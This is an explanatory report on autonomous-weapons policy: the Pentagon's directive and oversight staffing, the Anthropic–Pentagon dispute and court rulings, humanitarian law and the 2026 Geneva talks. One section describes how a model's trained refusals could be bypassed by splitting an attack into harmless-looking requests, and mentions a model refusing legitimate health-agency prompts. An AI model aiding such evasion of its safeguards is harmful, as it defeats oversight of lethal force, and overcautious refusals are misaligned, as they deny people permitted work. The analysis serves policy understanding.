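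The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to bring it into initial operation. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January. Creating a new combatant command requires authority from Congress, but the project's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. The current directive requires combatant commanders to use each weapon as its approval allows, which would apply to the new command too.

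### Who does the checking

The directive depends on people elsewhere in the Pentagon. Its senior reviewers must confirm that an AI weapon is consistent with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan with 64 efforts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) summarises a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that 29 of those efforts were incomplete as of April 2026. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised positions. A council meant to share advice across the department stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025.

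The GAO also looked at 10 of the more than 300 AI projects the Pentagon is building, including software that identifies targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the US broadcaster NPR, gives some of the answers to the GAO's survey of these projects. Six of the 10 respondents had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

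These answers raise concerns about particular projects, but they are weak evidence about the other 290 or so. Even if the GAO had chosen its 10 at random, four out of 10 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent of all projects. Some of the 10 were also at an early stage, when missing requirements are easier to add. NPR describes the respondents as officials, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes them as components of the department, so it is unclear how widely each answer was shared within a project.

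The staffing figures are firmer evidence of a problem, because they concern the whole department. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations but told the auditors it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. As of 22 October it had not carried out the recommendations. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the six principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions. In a speech in January, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as people want.

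The directive has the Pentagon's independent testing office set standards for realistic tests, and the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A senior reviewer can still refuse a weapon that tests poorly, but may have fewer results to go on if the office has fewer testers.

### When software counts as a weapon

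Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems. It uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system as one or more weapons combined with the related equipment, services and people needed to make it work. Targeting software could be part of that equipment, or a separate tool whose output happens to be useful to the people firing.

If software finds the rocket launcher shelling the brigade and an officer selects it as a target, the software is a decision-support system, which the directive normally does not cover. If engineers connect the same software directly to a missile battery, so that it picks trucks and fires at them without an operator selecting any, the combination is an autonomous weapon. The directive requires senior review when someone turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one, unless an exemption applies, and none would cover attacking trucks behind enemy lines.

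The directive restricts connecting AI to a weapon if the connection means an operator no longer selects the targets. It is much less useful when an operator remains but does little. For example, an officer who accepts forty software-generated targets in ten minutes has formally selected all of them. The directive requires understandable controls and trained operators, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

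*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. It says software now combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, work that people used to associate with the drone or missile. Reviewing the missile alone would therefore miss the software, which is the part most likely to choose wrongly.

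During the war with Iran, a US strike in Minab hit an elementary school and killed an estimated 120 children, NDTV reported. Three senators later cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The material the senators released did not independently establish this. If the reports are right, the error arose in data and software that the directive's senior reviewers would not normally have examined, even in a careful review of the weapon.

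Extending the review to all such software would have drawbacks. The same AI model may both summarise reports and rank targets, and its supplier may update it every few weeks. Three of the Pentagon's busiest officials cannot review every update. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Many uses of those systems will be unrelated to attacks. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes targets or sends instructions to a weapon, and let lower-level officials approve small updates.

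Congress is considering rules that would apply to some of this software. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Liang reports that it would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, let people intervene, and have a fail-safe for manual control. It would also write the existing review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by revising the directive.

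The committee's draft still would not require a person to approve each target. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and encourages the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons more. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In November, negotiators were still trying to agree on a combined text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain because Democrats will take control of both chambers in the next Congress.

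### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

British policy is similarly flexible. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. The JSP 936 framework has governed the ministry's adoption of AI since 2024, and each part of the ministry now has a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

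Britain may go further and allow AI to choose targets in war, according to a Financial Times report cited in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian article about the Pentagon's doctrine. This is thin evidence, since the article gives the claim only one sentence, and it includes no details of the weapons or limits the government has in mind. Letting AI choose targets might not contradict the 2022 policy, because a person who sets a weapon's area and target types beforehand counts as "involved" under that policy.

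China has publicly taken a stricter position. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations expert group, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, then adding a working stop button makes any weapon acceptable, including one that chooses people to kill.

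Russia has told the same group that human control is important but that each state should choose its forms and methods. On that view, the people who programmed the drones for the attack on Zaporizhzhia could claim they exercised control before launch. Israel says human judgment will always be an integral part of the process, applied at various stages of a weapon's life, including design and mission planning. None of these positions requires a person to approve every target.

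### Nuclear weapons

Governments have promised human control most clearly for nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is not legally binding and has no means of verification, which would be difficult because no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its launch software.

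Guidance that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its "associated guidance". The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex or later guidance may have restored the ban. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 still makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attaches no penalty to that policy.

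The Senate committee's draft would turn the promise into a ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang. Members of both parties had already sought such a ban in 2023. It is narrower than the Biden guidance, which also covered the steps that inform the president. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Under the committee's draft, software could interpret the warning data and recommend which cities or missile silos to strike, as long as a person made the decision to launch.

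## Can an AI company refuse to let its model fire weapons?

Even where government rules permit an autonomous weapon, the armed forces may have to buy its AI from a company that attaches conditions to the sale. In 2026 the Pentagon fought with Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, over two such conditions, one of which barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to drop that condition and has not been forced to, but the government blacklisted the company, and two courts have reached opposite results on whether the blacklisting was legal.

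### Two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they have had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

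The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

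Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become critical too, but said the most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous ones. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

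Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop "entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. That wording makes the exception narrow. It doesn't seem to cover a drone that an operator supervises and can override, or the use of Claude to rank targets for an officer who approves each one in a few seconds.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth had met Amodei two days before the statement. According to the undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's worries understandable, and said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility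 of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a danger while treating its product as essential.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this wider boycott.

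Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Amodei. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and the only change he still required was to a few words about the bulk collection of data. The blogger thezvi reproduces the email in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. If Michael meant what he wrote literally, the two sides had nothing left to settle about autonomous weapons when the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

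In his memo, Michael also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). According to the court record, the questioning was a remark by one Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

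Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, so another company that made the same refusal would risk far more than one contract.

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

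| | California | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Manipulate a product so as to disrupt or affect its function |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the first law concerns covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not covert. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

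In Washington, by contrast, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That designation therefore stayed in force despite Lin's ruling. A week after the ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

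In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. They read "otherwise manipulate" in the second law to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so openly. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC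 News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's reading is very broad, because every manufacturer decides how its product operates and AI companies routinely train their models to refuse some requests. Most suppliers will be unaffected, since the defence secretary still has to determine that a particular supplier endangers national security, but the majority left that judgment largely to the secretary. When Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, its main complaint was the breadth of the reading. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's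 Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. Neither ruling requires Anthropic to supply Claude for autonomous weapons, or requires the Pentagon to buy a model that comes with limits.

### What the other companies accepted

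Anthropic's competitors were quicker to reach agreements with the government. By late February, Elon Musk's xAI had signed one and Google was close to a deal, according to a New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic.

Since Hegseth's January order, "any lawful use" has been the Pentagon's standard clause for AI contracts. The clause leaves the question of who is responsible for a decision to use force to the law and to Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A company that accepts the clause without additions accepts whatever the directive requires at the time of an attack, even after the rewrite President Trump ordered in June. Anthropic's exception would have stayed the same however the Pentagon revised its policy.

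OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called it "safety theater". He runs Anthropic, a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. However, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

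Companies that sign may still be penalized for objecting later. NSPM-11, the June memorandum, orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The word "repeatedly" suggests a single refusal would not be enough. But a supplier that keeps objecting could lose its contract without the government having to show it is a supply-chain risk.

### A limit inside a classified network

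Anthropic restricts Claude on its commercial service by training the model to behave as intended, running software that detects harmful requests and can sometimes intervene, and making customers agree to a usage policy. Much of this stops working on a classified network. Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot then see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov does include a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

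The ban on autonomous warfare was therefore a promise by the customer. If a unit broke it by connecting Claude to a drone's targeting software, Anthropic would learn of this only if someone told it. It could then complain, go to court or withhold its next model, but the installed copy would keep working. The threat to withhold the next model has some force because AI models go out of date quickly, but it would not stop an immediate strike.

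A trained refusal is part of the model, so it needs no connection to the company. Its weakness is that the model has only the information it receives. If it receives an image and a prompt to identify whether the vehicle is a rocket launcher, the model may be unable to tell whether its answer will go into an analyst's report or to a missile. An engineer can divide an autonomous attack into many such requests, each of which looks harmless. A separate safety layer that screens requests would have the same weakness unless it could also monitor how the rest of the system used the answers.

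Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal in combat could get soldiers killed, which is the best argument for the Pentagon's insistence on knowing every limit in advance.

The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off mid-operation. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that after Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such access, the government said its "true concern" was limits that the company might secretly train into a model before delivery. This is technically possible because, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model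 before use, no test covers every situation, and testers could miss a refusal that appears only in rare conditions. The same is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" systems.

### Who should set the limit

The first argument for leaving these limits to the government is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also need equipment that does what they expect, and a supplier seldom knows the tactical situation. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, a company would have had a say in approving an attack. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to set conditions also has to accept the same right for a supplier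 with very different politics, which might refuse to let its model help defend an ally.

Anthropic argues that declining to sell a product for one use is different from commanding the armed forces. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei said that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic's argument holds as long as other suppliers exist. If only one company had an adequate model, or if all the leading companies insisted on the same exception, their refusal would in effect decide which weapons the country could have.

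The defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without Congress, which also weakens the argument that elected government should decide. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News. If that was true, Anthropic's exception would not have prevented anything the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The Pentagon was objecting to a private company's power to hold it to that position later.

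The argument for letting an AI company refuse is based on its knowledge of the model. Anthropic has trained and tested Claude and has seen it fail in ways a buyer may not anticipate. A rope maker that knows its rope frays on sharp rock should not sell it to climbers, even if they insist. The case for refusing is stronger with weapons, because many of the people at risk are civilians who had no part in the purchase.

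The Pentagon can reply that it tests weapons under realistic conditions, knows far more about combat than Anthropic does, and can reject a model that performs badly. It can add that models' reliability changes. Amodei was judging the models of February 2026, and the statement includes no error rate or test that would justify lifting the ban. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that better test results would not remove.

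The reliability argument best supports a temporary limit, with a published test that both Anthropic and the Pentagon's testers could run. A second check is more valuable because the Pentagon's AI oversight office is short of staff. But one company's refusal protects people only from that company's model. The Pentagon can put a competitor's model into the same drone, and the replacement may be less reliable than Claude.

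## Does international law require a human decision?

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires people to judge every attack, but it does not require a person to approve every target at the moment a weapon fires. Some attacks, however, cannot be judged well until shortly before the strike. Diplomats in Geneva have not agreed on a binding rule about how early a person may decide.

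Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to it. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, includes the same basic duties, though governments argue about the details.

### What the attacker has to judge

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or their property. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A rocket launcher meets this test by its nature, so a commander who approves an attack on one at noon can be fairly sure that it will still be a lawful target at two. A bus meets the test only while an army is using it. In its *Working paper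 submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers but returned to purely civilian use before the strike.

Targeting people lawfully is even harder, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at once. The rule does not specify who must notice the surrender or injury. But if the weapon cannot recognise it and nobody is watching, an approval given two hours earlier does not protect the soldier.

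Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for weighing the two. Software can estimate that a strike on a rocket launcher would kill two people in a farmhouse, but a commander has to decide whether stopping the launcher justifies those deaths. The advantage is large if the launcher is firing on a town and much smaller if it has run out of rockets. The judgment is a forecast, so the commander always makes it before the weapon hits. The rule sets no limit on how long before, but forecasts become less reliable as time passes.

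A commander can turn part of the judgment into a condition, for example that a drone must not attack if it detects anyone within 100 metres of the launcher. The drone then only has to check whether the condition is met. This can work for expected civilian harm if the sensors can detect people indoors. It works less well for military advantage, which can change because of events far from the drone, for example if the unit that the launcher was supporting retreats.

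Article 57 of the Protocol places the third set of duties, precautions in attack, on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They can do most of this before launch, but they must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

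The duty to cancel an attack comes closest to requiring a person during it, but a commander who cannot see the target will not learn of a reason to cancel. Armies have long fired shells they cannot call back, and the law accepts this. The word "feasible" partly closes this gap. If a brigade has drones with working video links, keeping a person on the link is feasible, and the brigade would need a good reason to send a drone without that person. But if an autonomous drone would kill fewer civilians than the brigade's artillery, the duty to choose the less harmful weapon favours the drone.

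Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. People make this judgment long before any battle, so it cannot replace the judgment about a particular attack. It can identify conditions for lawful use, such as using the weapon only in open desert and not in towns. Mexico defended reviews on roughly these grounds in Geneva, according to a United Nations transcript. With AI, reviewers have to predict how software will behave in surroundings where nobody has tested it, and the next update may make their finding obsolete.

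### From human duties to human control

The argument that existing law already implies human control starts from the premise that only people and the organisations they form have legal duties. The duties in Article 57 concern an attack, so a person must know enough about each attack to verify the target and forecast the harm. On this argument, someone who sends a weapon to search a province for a week has judged the plan but not the attacks. Panama told the expert group that the rules on attack "require a great deal of human control and reasoning", according to an automatic transcript of the group's final session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

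The United States holds that the same rules govern the effects of an attack and leave the choice of means to the armed forces. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, distinction and proportionality bind the people who use a weapon and do not require the weapon itself to make legal judgments. A commander can comply by choosing a suitable weapon, place and time. Sea mines are a good precedent for this view. For more than a century, navies have used mines that explode when a ship passes, and the law regulates how navies lay them without requiring anyone to approve each explosion. Land mines are a weaker precedent because most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

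The Red Cross wants new rules but accepts an important part of the American argument. Its delegate told the group that humanitarian law does "not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon system itself". On this account, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A person can do that before launch if the circumstances are narrow enough to foresee.

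The answer then depends largely on what counts as one attack. If the week-long search is a single attack, one judgment at the start might cover it. If each strike is an attack, each needs a judgment based on reasonably current information. The Protocol does not settle this for autonomous weapons, but its ban on bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective counts against the broad reading. A commander who approves "any tank in this province" does something similar if the province has towns in it. Without further approval, a ten-minute search of an empty valley is therefore easy to defend under existing law, but the week-long search of the province is very hard to defend.

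### The Red Cross proposal

The Red Cross wants a treaty that goes further than these rules. It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires
- weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people

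The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover development as well as use, "in all circumstances". All other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military objectives by nature. The user would also have to be able to deactivate the weapon and to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation, including the number of engagements. The Red Cross does not propose a maximum area or duration.

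For weapons like those already in use or in testing, the proposal would have these results:

| Weapon | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry gun that fires at intruders by itself | Prohibited | People trigger it |
| Drone that searches for soldiers | Prohibited | Its target profile represents people |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Permitted within limits | Missiles are military by nature |
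| Munition that searches for military radars | Permitted within limits | Military radars are military by nature |
| Drone that searches for civilian trucks carrying ammunition | Not permitted | The trucks are military only through their use |

The Red Cross gives three reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. First, it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Second, police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

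The ban would not protect soldiers inside a target. A drone could still attack a tank by itself and kill the crew, even if they had stopped fighting and were about to climb out. The distinction between people and objects is therefore blurred, though a tank is much harder than a soldier to confuse with a civilian. Armed forces can also object that infantry often attack on foot or on motorcycles, so the ban would rule out autonomous weapons against some of the most common targets at the front. The Red Cross sees this as a reason for the ban, because the legal protection of those targets can change in a second.

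### The September text

The states in the Geneva talks are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told their expert group to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. It adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though the official date is 4 September.

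The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a week later, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements define lethal autonomous weapons, confirm that humanitarian law applies to them, and list prohibitions and regulations. They require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the "international law applicable in armed conflict", and include measures for exercising both. They also cover testing, the rest of a weapon's life cycle, and responsibility for its use.

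The definition depends on what a weapon can do. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated before the adoption that neither a weapon's design purpose nor its primary function matters. A drone that can find its own targets would therefore seem to fall under the definition even if its operators always choose them. The Pentagon, by contrast, uses a weapon's intended use to decide whether it needs senior review. The definition excludes some attacks on a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained this phrase much as the Pentagon explains "specific target group": the personnel must have identified the group themselves, and a class of targets does not count, so the same doubt remains about the tanks that scatter.

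### Moving the word "human"

Earlier drafts required "human judgment and control", but the adopted text has "control and human judgment". "Human" described both nouns in the earlier phrase, so a person had to exercise the control as well as the judgment. The new wording arguably lets software supply some of the control, for example by keeping a drone inside a fixed area, as long as a person makes the judgment.

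Israel had objected to the old phrase because it could suggest continuous human control of the weapon's operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment as early as a weapon's design. Britain also supported the change, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may need. Portugal insisted that control is inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the rest of the draft paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. The United States had reportedly opposed the term "human control" in March and suggested "good faith human judgment and care".

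The delegations also disagreed about when people should exercise judgment. In 2025 the chair had asked whether a person could do so indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A proposal in the final week would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence. Canada thought people could take the necessary steps either before or during an attack, depending on the context. Because the group needed everyone's agreement, Canada's position became the only one it could adopt, and the text does not say that a person must approve a target after launch.

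The group's working draft listed practical measures. Human Rights Watch's statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), describes them as a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, a guarantee that only a human can change the mission's parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon. Canada did not regard these measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The Red Cross had argued that all of them were necessary and already a minimum. Some require only that a user *can* limit or deactivate the weapon, not that the user do so. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make essential safeguards optional.

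Other provisions were dropped before the adoption. The December 2025 draft had restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, as the Red Cross wants, but the July draft did not. On 3 September In den Bosch deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other matters. According to that day's United Nations transcript, the chair did so because delegations could not agree on a verb. Some would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

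The legal reference also changed. Panama and Bangladesh wanted it to cover international law broadly, including human rights law, while Israel wanted only humanitarian law. The United States suggested wording that Britain considered consistent with the Convention's preamble, and the chair then adopted the preamble's language. Human rights law limits killing more strictly than humanitarian law does, and each side can still argue over how much of human rights law applies in armed conflict.

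Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility, particularly on human judgment. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Turkey joined the consensus only after stating that every "must" in the text applies to each state to the extent of its existing obligations. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The text is not binding, so a state that ignored it would break international law only if it also broke an older rule.

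### A resolution and a review conference

The Convention's review conference in November was to make the next decision. In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution with the support of 163 states. The Red Cross described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

Support for such resolutions has not grown, but their requests have become more ambitious. The committee's first resolution, in 2023, passed by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. The vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, again with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views in a report. In 2025 the committee called on the experts to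 finish their elements with a view to future negotiations, and in 2026 it called for the negotiations themselves.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states on such matters, and a government gives up little by voting yes. Still, only about 67 UN members are outside the Convention. Even if all of them voted yes, about 96 of the 163 yes votes must have come from parties to the Convention, which is three-quarters of its 128 parties. Under majority voting, that would have been enough to start negotiations.

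The Convention works by consensus. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, reports that before the conference Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 countries in favour of negotiations, including 66 parties to the Convention. By early September the number was a record, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). During the week of the conference, more than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots.

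The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could even reduce harm in war. Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction at the conference. China was less explicit, having called in September for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain had also asked for an approach with broad support and did not call for a treaty.

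When the conference closed early on 21 November, it gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group is to work in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, Anews reports. The instrument could be a binding protocol to the Convention or a set of voluntary guidelines.

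Elaborating an instrument may look much like negotiating one, since diplomats will draft and dispute the same paragraphs, but no government has promised to accept a binding result. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

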